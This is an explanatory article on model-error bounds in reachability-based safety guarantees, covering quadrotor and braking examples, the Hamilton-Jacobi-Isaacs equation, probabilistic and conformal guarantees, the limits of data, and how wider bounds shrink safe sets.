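# Model-error bounds and the validity of model-based safety guarantees

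## How safety is proved from a model, and the choice it forces

A model-based safety guarantee is a mathematical proof that a controlled machine, such as a drone or a driverless car, will never enter a state its designers have ruled out. No one can describe a real machine's behavior exactly, so the proof uses a model, which is a mathematical or learned description that predicts the machine's next state from its current state and the action taken. The difference between the predicted state and the real one is the model error. For the proof to apply to the real machine, the engineer has to assume a limit on that error, called the model-error bound. Control engineers usually call it the disturbance bound, because they treat whatever the model leaves out as an outside push on the machine.

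The best-developed method of this kind is Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, which identifies the states from which a system can still avoid a safety violation. Akametalu (2018), in *A Learning-Based Approach to Safety for Uncertain Robotic Systems*, introduces the idea with a car approaching a yellow light. The driver can brake hard or accelerate hard, but at some combinations of speed and distance neither will keep the car out of the intersection when the light turns red. The analysis finds the combinations at which one of these actions will still work, and identifies which one.

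### A quadrotor between floor and ceiling

A small four-rotor helicopter that moves only up and down in a room illustrates the remaining terms. The example comes from *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* by Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), who flew such vehicles to test their methods. The state is the set of variables that is enough to predict what the system does next, here altitude and vertical velocity. The action is the motor thrust, from 0 to 1. In the model, altitude changes at a rate equal to the velocity, and velocity changes at a rate equal to the thrust times a constant, minus gravity (9.8 m/s²), plus a small fixed correction. Fisac and colleagues found the thrust constant and the correction by placing the vehicle on a scale and measuring how much the weight reading fell as the thrust rose.

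A model that simple leaves out a good deal. In their review *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) treat wind, motor wear and modelling mistakes all as disturbance. The quadrotor model combines them into a single extra term, an unknown acceleration that may vary with the state. The model-error bound is a range of accelerations assumed to contain that term, and this range may also vary with the state.

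The constraint set contains the acceptable states, which here are all altitudes from the floor at 0 metres to the ceiling at 2.8 metres. A state in this set can still be unsafe. Hsu and colleagues point out that a drone that hasn't hit anything yet is already unsafe if it is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) makes the same point about robots that still have room in front of them but can't use it because of their speed or orientation.

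Suppose, using invented but plausible figures, that full thrust accelerates the quadrotor upward at 5 m/s² in the model, and that the engineer assumes a model error of at most 1 m/s² in either direction. In the worst case, full thrust then delivers only 4 m/s², and a quadrotor descending at 2 m/s needs half a metre to stop. If it is descending at that speed at an altitude of 0.4 metres, it is still inside the constraint set, but an error within the bound will make it hit the floor whatever the controller does. The forbidden band is thinner under the ceiling because gravity slows the climb. With the motors off, the quadrotor decelerates at 8.8 m/s² or more, so it needs about 23 centimetres to stop when climbing at 2 m/s.

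The states that pass this kind of test make up the safe set. From each of them, some control policy (a rule that assigns an action to every state) keeps the system in the constraint set for every error within the bound.

The safety value function gives, for each state, the smallest clearance from floor or ceiling that the quadrotor will ever have if the controller acts optimally and the model error is as bad as the bound permits. A quadrotor descending at 2 m/s from 0.8 metres stops with 0.3 metres to spare, so the value is 0.3. From 0.4 metres at the same speed, the value is −0.1, because in the model the quadrotor ends up 0.1 metres below the floor. The function is nonnegative exactly on the computed safe set and larger further inside it. Yu and Fan (2026) observe in *LEAP-CBF* that the value measures clearance, which need not reflect how hard a push the system can withstand. For example,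 a robot moving away from a nearby obstacle has little clearance but may still be very difficult to push into the obstacle.

### The game against the worst error

The stopping distances above were easy to work out because the worst error for a falling quadrotor is obvious. In a system with more moving parts, the worst error at one moment may depend on what the controller plans to do next. Reachability analysis handles this by treating the problem as a game between the controller and an imagined adversary. The controller picks actions to keep the smallest clearance as large as possible, while the adversary picks errors within the bound to make it as small as possible. A controller that stays safe against this adversary also stays safe against every milder error within the bound.

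The adversary also gets a small advantage, because it can take account of the controller's action at each instant before choosing an error. Air resistance doesn't choose its effect this way, but *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a tutorial on the method, explains that the advantage stands in for bad luck, since one of the possible errors will happen to be the worst for whatever the controller has chosen. Recent work such as *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) sets up the game in the same way, with the same deliberately pessimistic notion of safety. The advantage makes no difference for the quadrotor, because the error adds to the acceleration regardless of the thrust. Fisac and colleagues note that under this condition the outcome is the same if the controller has the advantage instead.

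The solution of the game is the safety value function, and it satisfies one equation, which bears the names of Hamilton, Jacobi and Isaacs:

$$\min\Big\{\,c(x)-V,\;\;V_t+\max_{a\in A}\;\min_{e\in E(x)}\;\nabla V\cdot f(x,a,e)\Big\}=0,\qquad V(x,T)=c(x)$$

Here *x* is the state, *a* is an action from the available actions *A*, *e* is the model error, and *E*(*x*) is the bound on that error at *x*. The function *f* gives the rate at which the state changes under the model with the error included. The function *c* is the current clearance, which is the distance to the floor or ceiling, whichever is nearer, and is negative outside the constraint set. *V*, short for *V*(*x*,*t*), is the value of the game played from *x* at time *t* until time *T*. *V*ₜ is its rate of change with time at a fixed state, and ∇*V* is its slope along each state variable.

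The condition on the right applies when no time remains, so the smallest clearance still to come is the present clearance. Inside the braces, the entry *c* − *V* can't be negative, because the value is a minimum over the whole future, including the present, and so can't exceed the present clearance. The longer entry is the rate at which the value changes as the system moves. Its inner minimum is taken over the errors within the bound, which gives the worst case for each action, and its outer maximum is taken over the actions, which gives the best of those worst cases. The smaller of the two entries must equal zero, so at any state either the clearance is smallest now, or it will be smallest later and the value stays constant along the path while both players play optimally.

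For a quadrotor dropping toward the floor, more upward velocity is always safer, so the maximum is at full thrust and the minimum is at the strongest downward error. These two values gave the figure of 4 m/s². Near the ceiling, the maximum is instead at the lowest thrust and the minimum is at the strongest upward error.

As the final time *T* moves further into the future, the value inside the safe set converges to a limit that depends only on the state. A computer finds this limit on a grid of states. In the procedure Akametalu describes, it starts with the present clearance at every grid point, replaces each entry with the smaller of that clearance and the best worst-case value one short time step later, and repeats until the numbers stop changing. The grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Akametalu puts the practical limit at about six. Derajić has since trained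 neural networks to approximate the value for robots with up to 13 state variables, but this adds a second source of error, in the value function itself.

The model-error bound appears only once in the equation, under the inner minimum, so the choice of bound affects the guarantee only through that minimum.

### Why the method suits a system that learns

Reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trial and error, is awkward to use on a real aircraft. An untrained controller will issue nonsensical commands, and even a half-trained one can go wrong. In *Reducing Conservativeness in Safety Guarantees by Learning Disturbances Online*, Gillula and Tomlin (2012) wrote that researchers had seldom trained controllers on physical robots because spurious training data might provoke a catastrophic action. One early remedy was to let the learner switch only among controllers that engineers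 had prepared in advance, which gave solid guarantees but greatly limited what it could learn.

A safety filter, by contrast, is a supervisor that lets any controller act freely and overrides it only when the safety analysis requires. In the rule that Fisac and colleagues use, the filter applies whatever action the learner proposes while the safety value is above zero. Otherwise it imposes the computed safe action, the one that attains the outer maximum in the equation.

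The filter can safely wait to step in until the system reaches the edge of the safe set, where the value is zero. Physical motion is continuous, so the system cannot leave the set without passing through this edge, and there the safe action keeps the value from falling for every error within the bound. The quadrotor descending at 2 m/s can therefore follow any command until it is half a metre above the floor, when the filter applies full thrust. Control engineers call this the least-restrictive control law.

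The argument makes no assumptions about how the learner works. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) calls safety filters "policy-agnostic" for this reason. The learner can be a neural network that changes in mid-flight, or even an untrained one, which Fisac and colleagues used at the start of one of their quadrotor flights. Akametalu describes the main insight as separating safety from learning, so that engineers can solve the safety problem once and use any learning algorithm with the result.

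When Fisac and colleagues' filter intervenes, it imposes the full safe action, which produces the largest predicted gain in value. If the bound is right, it would be enough to use the action closest to the learner's that keeps the value from falling, but the larger gain is useful if the model is wrong. Because a computer acts at fixed intervals, a filter that waited for the value to reach exactly zero could also act too late. Hsu and colleagues therefore state the rule one step ahead, so that the filter allows an action if the next state stays inside the safe set for every error within the bound.

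### Which bound?

All of this holds if the true model error lies within the bound. So the engineer has to pick one.

It is always possible to choose a bound that is certain to be true. Hsu and colleagues mention the extreme case, in which the model lets the disturbance carry the system to any state at the next step. No observation could contradict this model, and for the same reason no one can use it to prove anything useful. Among less extreme bounds, the looser the bound, the less it can prove. If the engineer of the invented quadrotor allows for an error of 4 m/s² instead of 1, full thrust brakes at only 1 m/s² in the worst case. A descent at 2 m/s then needs two metres to stop, so the filter permits that speed only in the top 80 centimetres of the room. If the allowed error exceeds 5 m/s², the disturbance can overpower the motors and the safe set is empty.

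Now suppose the engineer keeps the bound at 1 m/s², but the true error near the floor is 2.5 m/s² downward. The filter intervenes half a metre above the floor, as designed. Full thrust brakes at only 2.5 m/s², so the quadrotor would need 0.8 metres to stop, and it hits the floor at about 1.2 m/s. Every step of the proof was valid, but the proof assumed an error of at most 1 m/s², so it never applied to this vehicle.

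Gillula and Tomlin tried to avoid this dilemma in 2012. They already had a scheme that wrapped a learning controller inside a reachability-based one. Gillula (2013), in *Guaranteeing safe online machine learning via reachability analysis*, demonstrates it on a simulated pendulum and on a quadrotor that had to keep a ground vehicle in view. They wanted safety that was "neither too liberal nor too conservative", so they learned the worst-case disturbances from flight data, let them vary by state, and periodically recomputed the safe set. The resulting quadrotor altitude controller outperformed the one they had tuned by hand.

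In 2014 Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues, in *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes*, objected that this approach had no principled way to update the bound. Engineers still needed a rule for handling outliers, measurement noise and states the vehicle had never visited. A conservative worst-case bound shrinks the region in which the system can learn, sometimes to nothing, but reachability methods cannot guarantee safety if the bound misses the true disturbance. The computed safe set, they wrote, has to lie inside the true one, which is the set an engineer would compute with perfect knowledge of the error, and ideally the two would be identical.

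Fisac and colleagues stated the dilemma in general terms three years later. They describe "the contingency of all guarantees upon the validity of the model" as a fundamental limitation of any model-based safety analysis. They say the bound should be as tight as possible, to give the learner room, but wide enough to capture the unknown dynamics with confidence. This takes more than careful tuning, because the two demands require different knowledge. Before the vehicle takes off, an engineer can compute how much room a given bound leaves, but whether the bound is true depends on how the real machine behaves in states it may not have visited.

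Akametalu compares the situation to learning to drive. A new driver goes slowly and brakes often, but she can go faster just as safely once she knows the car and the other drivers better. The comparison suggests that data can ease the dilemma, but data has not eliminated it. In simulations that So and colleagues ran in 2026, wider disturbance bounds made reachability-based filters safer but also made them intervene more, and brief disturbances that exceeded the assumed bounds led to collisions. The researchers propose limiting the disturbance's total effort over time instead of its size at each instant, which allows short, violent gusts. The engineer must still choose the limit, and the guarantee covers only disturbances whose total effort stays below it.

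## What a model-based guarantee does and does not assert

Reachability analysis proves that, if certain premises hold, a quadrotor that starts in the safe set will stay between floor and ceiling for as long as it flies, provided a filter applies the safe action at the set's edge. The quadrotor that hit the floor at 1.2 m/s in the earlier example violated one premise, the bound on the model error. The theorem depends on at least four more, most of which don't appear in the equation.

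### The premises

A model-based guarantee covers a harm only if the constraint set excludes it. Fisac and colleagues limit only the quadrotor's altitude, so a vehicle that drifts sideways into a wall at an altitude of 1.5 metres stays within the set and counts as safe under the theorem.

The model also has to contain the right variables. Altitude and vertical velocity are enough only if nothing else affects the vertical motion, and Fisac and colleagues relied on a separate on-board controller to keep the vehicle steady sideways. They also assume that the unmodelled acceleration is a fixed function of altitude and velocity. If the battery weakens, the unmodelled acceleration at the same altitude and velocity will differ between the first minute and the tenth. For conditions that drift slowly, they suggest adding time as a variable when estimating it.

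The guarantee also requires the error bound to contain the true error. The usual form of the theorem assumes this at every state, though Fisac and colleagues show that it can be enough for the bound to hold on a single boundary inside the safe set.

The guarantee assumes that the controller has access to the state and that its commands take effect. In the laboratory, a motion-capture system measured the quadrotor's position, and a laptop computed each command and sent it over a wireless link. A lost message would violate this assumption even if the model of the air and the motors were perfect.

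Finally, the computation has to be correct. The proof concerns the exact solution of the equation, but the controller reads its values from look-up tables that may be slightly inaccurate between grid points, and the program may have bugs.

According to the theorem, the vehicle does no harm if all five premises hold. The theorem is false only if every premise holds and harm still occurs. If a premise is false and the vehicle crashes, the theorem is still true, so the engineer learns nothing about the crash by checking the proof again.

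A false error bound doesn't mean the quadrotor will crash. If the true error near the floor is 2.5 m/s² upward, it exceeds a bound of 1 m/s² but pushes the quadrotor away from the floor. Failing to obtain a guarantee also doesn't show that the system is dangerous. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, make this point about barrier certificates, which are functions that separate a system's starting states from its unsafe ones. For nonlinear systems, a failed search for a certificate doesn't show whether the system is safe.

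### What one failure would refute

Engineers use "guarantee" for at least four kinds of assurance about the model error. One way to tell them apart is by what an engineer could conclude from a single failure.

The reachability proof gives a worst-case assurance that covers every error within the bound, without assigning probabilities to those errors. If a quadrotor starts in the safe set and still hits the floor, at least one premise was false. The collision alone doesn't show which one, although a recorded acceleration error outside the bound would suggest that the bound was wrong. A long record without collisions is much weaker evidence that the premises are true, because the worst errors may not have occurred yet.

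Gaussian (bell-curve) noise has no largest possible value, so no finite bound is certain to contain it. *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues, 2019) handles such noise separately. For the remaining model error, it describes the real system by an unknown parameter with a known prior, a probability distribution that represents what the engineer believes about the parameter. It then requires a set that contains the error at every state, action and time with at least a chosen probability under that prior.

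A particular vehicle has only one value of the parameter, so if the bound is false for that vehicle, it is false on every flight, even if the vehicle never reaches a state where that matters. A probability of 99% therefore does not mean that the bound fails on one flight in a hundred. One violation is consistent with the 99%, but it is strong evidence against the prior. Suppose the engineer had allowed a 10% chance that the prior was badly wrong, and a 50% chance of a violation if it was. After one violation, that 10% should rise to about 85%.

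Guarantees also differ in what their probability covers. Wabersich and colleagues require all errors to lie within the bound at once. Fisac and colleagues' bound contains the error with probability *p* at each state separately. If *p* is 95% and the errors at twenty states are independent, the bound has only a 36% chance of holding at all twenty. Errors at neighbouring states tend to be similar, so the real figure would be higher, but it can't exceed 95%.

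Conformal prediction sets an error bound from errors observed on held-out calibration data. The probability it guarantees is an average over possible draws of that data. Suppose an engineer records 99 prediction errors and takes the 95th smallest as the bound. If the next error arises in the same way as the recorded ones (the exchangeability assumption), it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it falls within the bound with probability 95%.

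That figure is an average over every set of 99 errors the engineer might have recorded and over the next error. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, explain that such a guarantee for a robot holds on average over runs, not for an individual run. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that the coverage from one particular calibration set need not be close to the stated level. Lindemann and colleagues give the distribution of this coverage when the errors vary continuously. For 99 recorded errors, the mean is 95% and the standard deviation is about 2 percentage points, and about one calibration set in forty gives true coverage below 90%.

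A single miss does not refute the guarantee, since the engineer should expect one in twenty. Even a miss rate of 10% over a long deployment could come from either an unlucky calibration set or a change in conditions.

A safety filter normally runs with one calibration set, so *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (Lee, Han and Chung, 2026) widens the bound until the stated coverage holds for all but a small fraction of calibration sets. In 10,000 simulated trials of one car following another, 99.97% met the safety target, where the theory required 85%. The simulation drew the lead car's acceleration independently at every step, as the theory assumes, but a real driver who is braking now will probably still be braking a tenth of a second later.

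Lee and colleagues also point out that covering prediction errors does not by itself guarantee safety, and that earlier methods needed further assumptions to do so. Part of the difficulty is that the system must stay safe over many steps. By their formula, a 95% chance of staying safe for twenty steps requires that the probability of a prediction error falling outside its bound be about 0.25% at each step.

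The remaining kind of assurance concerns a long-run average over time. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the bound after every observation, widening it after a miss and tightening it slightly after a hit. If the target miss rate is α, the working miss rate starts at α₁, and the step size of the adjustment is γ, then after *T* observations

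$$\left|\frac{\text{number of misses}}{T}-\alpha\right|\;\le\;\frac{\max\{\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma}{T\gamma}$$

This holds for any sequence of data, so no flight record could contradict it. If the average went outside the limit, the program would have to contain a mistake.

The inequality needs few assumptions, but it limits only the average miss rate. Gibbs and Candès predicted stock-market volatility with a target of 10% and a step size of 0.005, so the working miss rate falls by 0.45 percentage points after each miss. An unfavourable sequence of data could make the first 23 bounds fail in a row, after which the working rate drops below zero and the method issues an infinite bound. It then needs 207 successful bounds to bring the average miss rate back to 10%. That may be acceptable for daily volatility forecasts, but a quadrotor can hit the floor during the first 23 misses, and an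 infinite bound afterwards would leave it with an empty safe set.

Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) prove in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that forcing average coverage to approach its target faster than 1/√*T* makes coverage at individual moments stray further from the target than it otherwise would, even when the data are well behaved. The fixed step size of Gibbs and Candès enforces a rate of 1/*T*, so the result applies to it.

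### Why finite data cannot supply the bound

The bound is the premise that engineers would most like to take from measurements. Suppose the quadrotor has flown through a thousand states and the engineer knows the model error at each of them exactly. Let *e*(*x*) be any function that fits these measurements, let *r*(*x*) be the distance from state *x* to the nearest visited state, and let *w* be a state the vehicle has never visited. Then, for any number *M*, the function

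$$e_M(x)=e(x)+M\,\frac{r(x)}{r(w)}$$

fits the measurements equally well, because *r* is zero at every visited state. At *w* it differs from *e* by *M*, which can be as large as anyone likes. So the measurements alone put no limit on the error at *w*.

Regier and Stark (2013), in *Mini-Minimax Uncertainty Quantification for Emulators*, address this argument to scientists who approximate a slow computer program from a limited number of runs. They note that knowing that the function is continuous doesn't help. This is because *e*ₘ in the formula above is continuous whenever *e* is.

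A limit on how fast the error can change between states, called a Lipschitz constant, lets the engineer bound the error at states where it wasn't measured. Suppose the engineer measures an error of 0.3 m/s² while the quadrotor hovers at one metre, and knows that the error changes by at most 0.5 m/s² per metre of altitude. At 0.2 metres, the error must then lie between −0.1 and 0.7 m/s², so a bound of 1 m/s² is valid there. If the error can change by 2 m/s² per metre, the range is −1.3 to 1.9 m/s², and the measurement no longer guarantees that bound.

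But the engineer can't determine the constant from the data either. The steepest slope between two measured points is only a lower bound on it, because the function may be steeper somewhere between them. *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes* (2020) illustrates the problem with a function that rises and falls periodically. For any finite number of samples, some such function has a peak at every sampled point, and the engineer can't rule out valleys between them without knowing how fast the function can change.

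Regier and Stark analysed 1,154 runs of the Community Atmosphere Model, a climate simulation with 21 adjustable parameters, under the most favourable assumption available, that the function is no steeper than the data require. The largest possible error of the best approximation was no smaller than it would have been after a single run at the centre of the parameter range. A quadrotor with two state variables is a far easier case, because a few hundred flights could cover its states densely. This advantage disappears quickly in larger systems, because the number of samples needed for a given density grows exponentially with the number of variables.

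Samari and colleagues survey methods that derive formal guarantees from data and sort them by how they generalize from sampled states to unsampled ones. Some methods assume that samples are independent draws from a fixed distribution. This lets them bound the probability that a new draw will violate the safety condition, but not the error at any particular unsampled state. Others assume a Lipschitz constant. Fisac and colleagues estimate the error with Gaussian processes, which have smoothness assumptions built into the prior.

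A third group relies on the structure of the system. If physics implied that the quadrotor's error could only grow as it descends, one measurement near the floor would bound the error at every higher altitude, however abruptly the error changed with altitude. Such an assumption can be far easier to defend than a Lipschitz constant, but it still needs a justification other than the measurements.

### Is the condition trivial?

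Someone might object that it seems pointless to call this guarantee conditional when all empirical knowledge is conditional. An eclipse prediction also depends on premises that no finite set of observations can prove, and astronomers don't attach a warning to it.

The objection is right about the logic, but it overlooks that the engineer chooses the bound, while nobody chooses the law of gravity used to predict an eclipse. An engineer whose safe set comes out empty can narrow the bound, rerun the analysis and get a larger set with an equally valid proof. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes a related danger in risk assessment, where people who set up a model with a desired outcome in mind tend to reach it.

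Premises also differ in how likely they are to be true, and this matters most when an analysis reports a very small chance of failure. Ord and colleagues point out that a safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the report's own argument is sound. Call this probability *p*ₛₒᵤₙ𝒹 in words "the reported figure", let *q* be the chance that the argument is flawed, and let the last term below stand for the probability of a catastrophe in that case. The probability that a decision-maker needs is

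$$p_{\text{total}}=(1-q)\,p_{\text{sound}}+q\,p_{\text{flawed}}$$

Suppose an analysis puts the chance of failure at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis is wrong, in which case the chance of failure is 10%. The possibility that the analysis is wrong contributes 0.01 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, to the total chance of failure. The possibility that it is right adds just under one in a million, so the total is about one in a thousand, a thousand times the reported figure. Refining the analysis until it gives one in a billion would barely change this total, but halving the chance that the analysis is wrong would roughly halve it.

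For a risk that is already large, the correction is negligible. Ord and colleagues give the example of an estimate that moves from 10% to 10.001%. The condition matters when the estimated risk is small, and this is the best answer to the objection that it is trivial. A worst-case theorem is the extreme case, because it sets the chance of failure at zero if its premises hold, so all of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that they don't.

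Fisac and colleagues use the same decomposition at a single state. If the bound holds at that state, the safe action is certain to keep the safety value from falling. The action may also do so when the bound fails, so the probability that the value does not fall is at least the probability that the bound holds.

### Where a one-percent doubt could come from

Ord and colleagues classify the ways an argument can fail as errors of theory, model or calculation. Their evidence on calculation comes partly from hospitals, where about 1–2% of drug administrations involve a dose error, even though a patient's life may depend on the arithmetic. They assume that risk analysts are more careful and estimate about one mistake per thousand simple calculations. Software also introduces errors. A bug in a widely used search routine in the standard Java libraries went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared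 only with very large lists.

The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 is an example of model failure. The designers understood the underlying physics well, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, so they predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Their mistake resembles that of an engineer who leaves out a variable that affects a quadrotor's vertical motion.

Small doubts also add up over a long argument. One safety analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk of a catastrophe below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had only a one in ten thousand chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong. Two researchers found and repaired a gap in the argument after the accelerator had been running for five years.

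*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in part of an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That part had seven components, and 95% confidence in the conclusion required 99.3% confidence in each. The calculation assumes that the components are independent and must all hold. On the same assumptions, if each of the quadrotor theorem's five premises had a 1 in 500 chance of being false, there would be about a 1% chance that at least one was false.

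Ord and colleagues also use retractions to estimate how often scientific papers contain serious flaws. One statistical model of biomedical papers suggests that between 0.1% and 1% would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. None of this evidence concerns reachability analysis, so 1% is only a rough guide. For a system that learns, 1% may well be too low, because the system will enter states where nobody has measured the error. An engineer who sets Fisac and colleagues' *p* to 99% accepts a 1% chance that the bound is wrong at each state, before considering any other premise.

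The 10% chance of failure given a flawed analysis is even harder to estimate, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge. Some errors outside the bound are harmless, but a learner that often flies near the edge of the safe set will be exposed to the harmful ones. The conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact figure. At 1%, the total probability of failure is still one in ten thousand, a hundred times the probability given in the analysis.

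Ord and colleagues do not think this makes the situation hopeless, because a second argument that is independent of the first reduces the chance that both are wrong. A physical safeguard can also reduce the risk. Fisac and colleagues mention an earlier project in which an aerobatic quadrotor flew inside a safety net. If a net failed to save the vehicle in one fall out of twenty, it would cut a one-in-a-thousand risk of losing the vehicle to one in twenty thousand, whatever the model error was. A second reachability analysis based on the same flight data would help much less, since a false bound would probably undermine both analyses.

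## How a wider error bound shrinks the safe set

Measurements alone can't establish a bound, so a cautious engineer will set it wider than any error she has recorded. A wider bound is more likely to be valid, but it can only remove states from the safe set. How many it removes depends on how much spare control the machine has and on which states and actions have a wide bound.

### Why widening the bound never adds a state

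Suppose a wide error bound contains a narrow one at every state. If a state is in the safe set for the wide bound, then some control policy starting from that state keeps the system in the constraint set for every error within the wide bound. Those errors include every error within the narrow bound, so the same policy works for the narrow bound, and the state is in that bound's safe set too. The safe set for the wide bound therefore lies inside the safe set for the narrow one.

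The Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation leads to the same conclusion. A wider bound adds errors to the set over which the equation's inner minimum is taken, which can only lower that minimum or leave it unchanged. A wider bound therefore never raises the safety value at any state.

Akametalu and colleagues proved a stronger version in 2014. If a controller can keep the system inside a region for every error within one bound, it can also do so for any second bound that lies within the first along the region's edge. The errors that the second bound allows in the interior don't matter, because the system has to cross the edge to leave.

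These results don't cover two bounds that overlap without one containing the other. If the quadrotor's engineer replaces a bound of 1 m/s² in either direction with a range of 1 to 3 m/s² downward, the safe set loses states near the floor and gains some near the ceiling.

### A vehicle braking for a wall

In a simple case, the loss is easy to calculate. A vehicle drives straight at a wall. In the model its brakes deliver 5 m/s², and the bound *D* is the most by which they may fall short of that. The state consists of the distance *s* to the wall and the speed *v*. In the worst case the brakes deliver 5 − *D*, and the vehicle needs *v*²/2(5 − *D*) metres to stop. A state is therefore safe when

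$$v^2\le 2(5-D)\,s$$

On a chart of speed against distance, the safe set is the area under the curve where the two sides are equal. For distances up to some limit *L*, that area is

$$\int_0^L\sqrt{2(5-D)\,s}\;ds=\tfrac{2}{3}\sqrt{2(5-D)}\;L^{3/2}$$

so it scales with the square root of 5 − *D*, whatever the limit.

Conservatism is the share of truly safe states that an analysis excludes. If the brakes' true shortfall is 2 m/s² and *D* = 3, the computed safe set has √(2/3), or about 82%, of the area of the true one, so the conservatism is about 18%.

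| Bound *D* (m/s²) | Worst-case braking (m/s²) | Permitted speed at 12.5 m (m/s) | Truly safe states refused if the shortfall is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 10 | none, but the bound is false |
| 2 | 3 | 8.66 | none |
| 3 | 2 | 7.07 | 18% |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 42% |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | all with the vehicle moving |

With *D* = 1, the computed safe set is about 15% larger than the true one, and a vehicle at the edge of the computed set will hit the wall.

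Each increase of 1 m/s² in *D* lowers the permitted speed by more than the one before. Going from 1 to 2 lowers it by 1.3 m/s, and going from 4 to 5 lowers it by 5 m/s. The effect of an overly wide bound therefore depends on how much braking is left. If the brakes work perfectly, a bound that is too wide by 1 m/s² excludes about 11% of the safe states, but if the true shortfall is 4 m/s², the same excess means the vehicle may not move at all.

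A given error bound shrinks the safe set by the same amount however likely the errors are. A bound of 4 m/s² excludes the same states whether the brakes lose that much every week or once in a century. *Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Spacecraft Collision Avoidance* (2026) makes this point about a spacecraft that has to avoid another one. The analysis allows for every manoeuvre within the other craft's assumed limits, regardless of likelihood, and the paper calls such a bound "inherently conservative".

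For the vehicle, one formula gives the safe set for every *D*. More complicated systems rarely have such a formula, so an engineer who changes the bound has to repeat the computation. *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (2022) avoids repeating it by making the size of the bound an extra input to the computed set, so a drone's safe set can shrink in flight if the wind picks up.

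### When no safe state remains

At *D* = 5 the vehicle can still stay safe by not moving. A hovering quadrotor can't do this, so its safe set can be empty. *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (Trodden, Maestre and Ishii, 2025) derives formulas for the error size beyond which no control policy can keep a linear system within its constraints.

An example with one variable shows where the threshold comes from. Suppose a balancing robot's tilt grows by a factor λ at each time step without correction. The controller can correct the tilt by up to *U* per step, and then an error of up to *W*, which the controller can't foresee, adds to it. The tilt must stay between −*X* and *X*. In this example, λ = 1.25, *U* = 5 and *X* = 20, in arbitrary units.

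Even if the controller aims for zero tilt, the error can leave the tilt at *W*. By the next step the tilt has grown to 1.25*W*, and the controller has to cancel all of it to aim for zero again. If *W* is greater than 4, the controller can't cancel it all. The next error then adds to what is left, and the tilt keeps growing until it passes the limit.

In general the threshold is *U*/λ. Trodden and colleagues point out that for an unstable system it does not depend on the size of the constraint set, as long as that set is reasonably large compared with the available control. Doubling the robot's permitted tilt will delay its fall, but the safe set will still be empty. A larger constraint set does help a stable system, in which λ is below 1 and deviations shrink by themselves, because the threshold is then *U* + (1 − λ)*X*.

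An adversary can sometimes defeat a controller without matching its full strength. In the unstable example, an error just above 4 defeats a controller with a strength of 5, because the controller must also counteract the instability.

### How error builds up over a prediction

The robot doesn't fall over at once, so the answer also depends on how far ahead the analysis looks. If nobody corrects the tilt, ten errors of size 1 in the same direction add up to about 33 in the unstable case, when λ is 1.25, because the model's dynamics magnify the early errors at every later step. The same ten errors add up to 10 when λ is 1, and to less than 5 when λ is 0.8.

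The controller's corrections build up in the same way, but they lag one step behind because the controller can't correct an error before it occurs. The largest error that a controller can withstand for *k* steps, from the best possible starting tilt, is therefore

$$W_k=\frac{X+U\,(1+\lambda+\dots+\lambda^{k-2})}{1+\lambda+\dots+\lambda^{k-1}}$$

where the bracket in the numerator is zero for *k* = 1. For the robot this gives 20 for one step, 11.1 for two, 6.8 for four, 5.9 for five and 4.5 for ten, and it approaches the threshold of 4 as *k* grows. With an error bound of 6, a controller can keep the robot within its limits for four steps from some starting tilts, but not for five steps from any.

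The set of states that are safe for *k* + 1 steps lies inside the set that is safe for *k* steps, so once one of these sets is empty, all later ones are too. But a set that isn't empty at a short horizon may be empty at a longer one. An engineer who looks only four steps ahead could accept a bound of 6 without noticing that it leaves no state safe over a longer horizon.

### Tightened constraints

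Many safety filters avoid the heavy computation needed to find a safe set on a grid. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) proposes a filter that searches for a backup plan at every time step. The plan is a sequence of actions, the first of which is as close as possible to the action the learner proposed. In the model, the plan must end after *N* steps in a region where the engineer already has a safe controller.

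The real system will drift away from the plan. To leave room for the drift, the filter holds the planned states to limits that get stricter with each step, a technique that control engineers call constraint tightening. If a constraint limits some quantity to 1, the plan may only let it reach 1 − ε*ᵢ* at step *i*, where

$$\varepsilon_i=\varepsilon\,\frac{1-\sqrt{\rho}^{\,i}}{1-\sqrt{\rho}}$$

Here ε is the tightening at the first step, and larger model errors require a larger ε. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, is roughly the share of the squared deviation from the plan that remains after one step of feedback.

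Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that had to learn to swing upright without overshooting by more than 5 degrees. They used ε = 0.02, ρ = 0.99 and plans of 20 steps. The formula tightens each limit by 2% at the first step, about 20% at the tenth and 38% at the last. Each plan has to end with the pendulum hanging within 30 degrees of straight down, and the tightening reduces this range to about 19 degrees.

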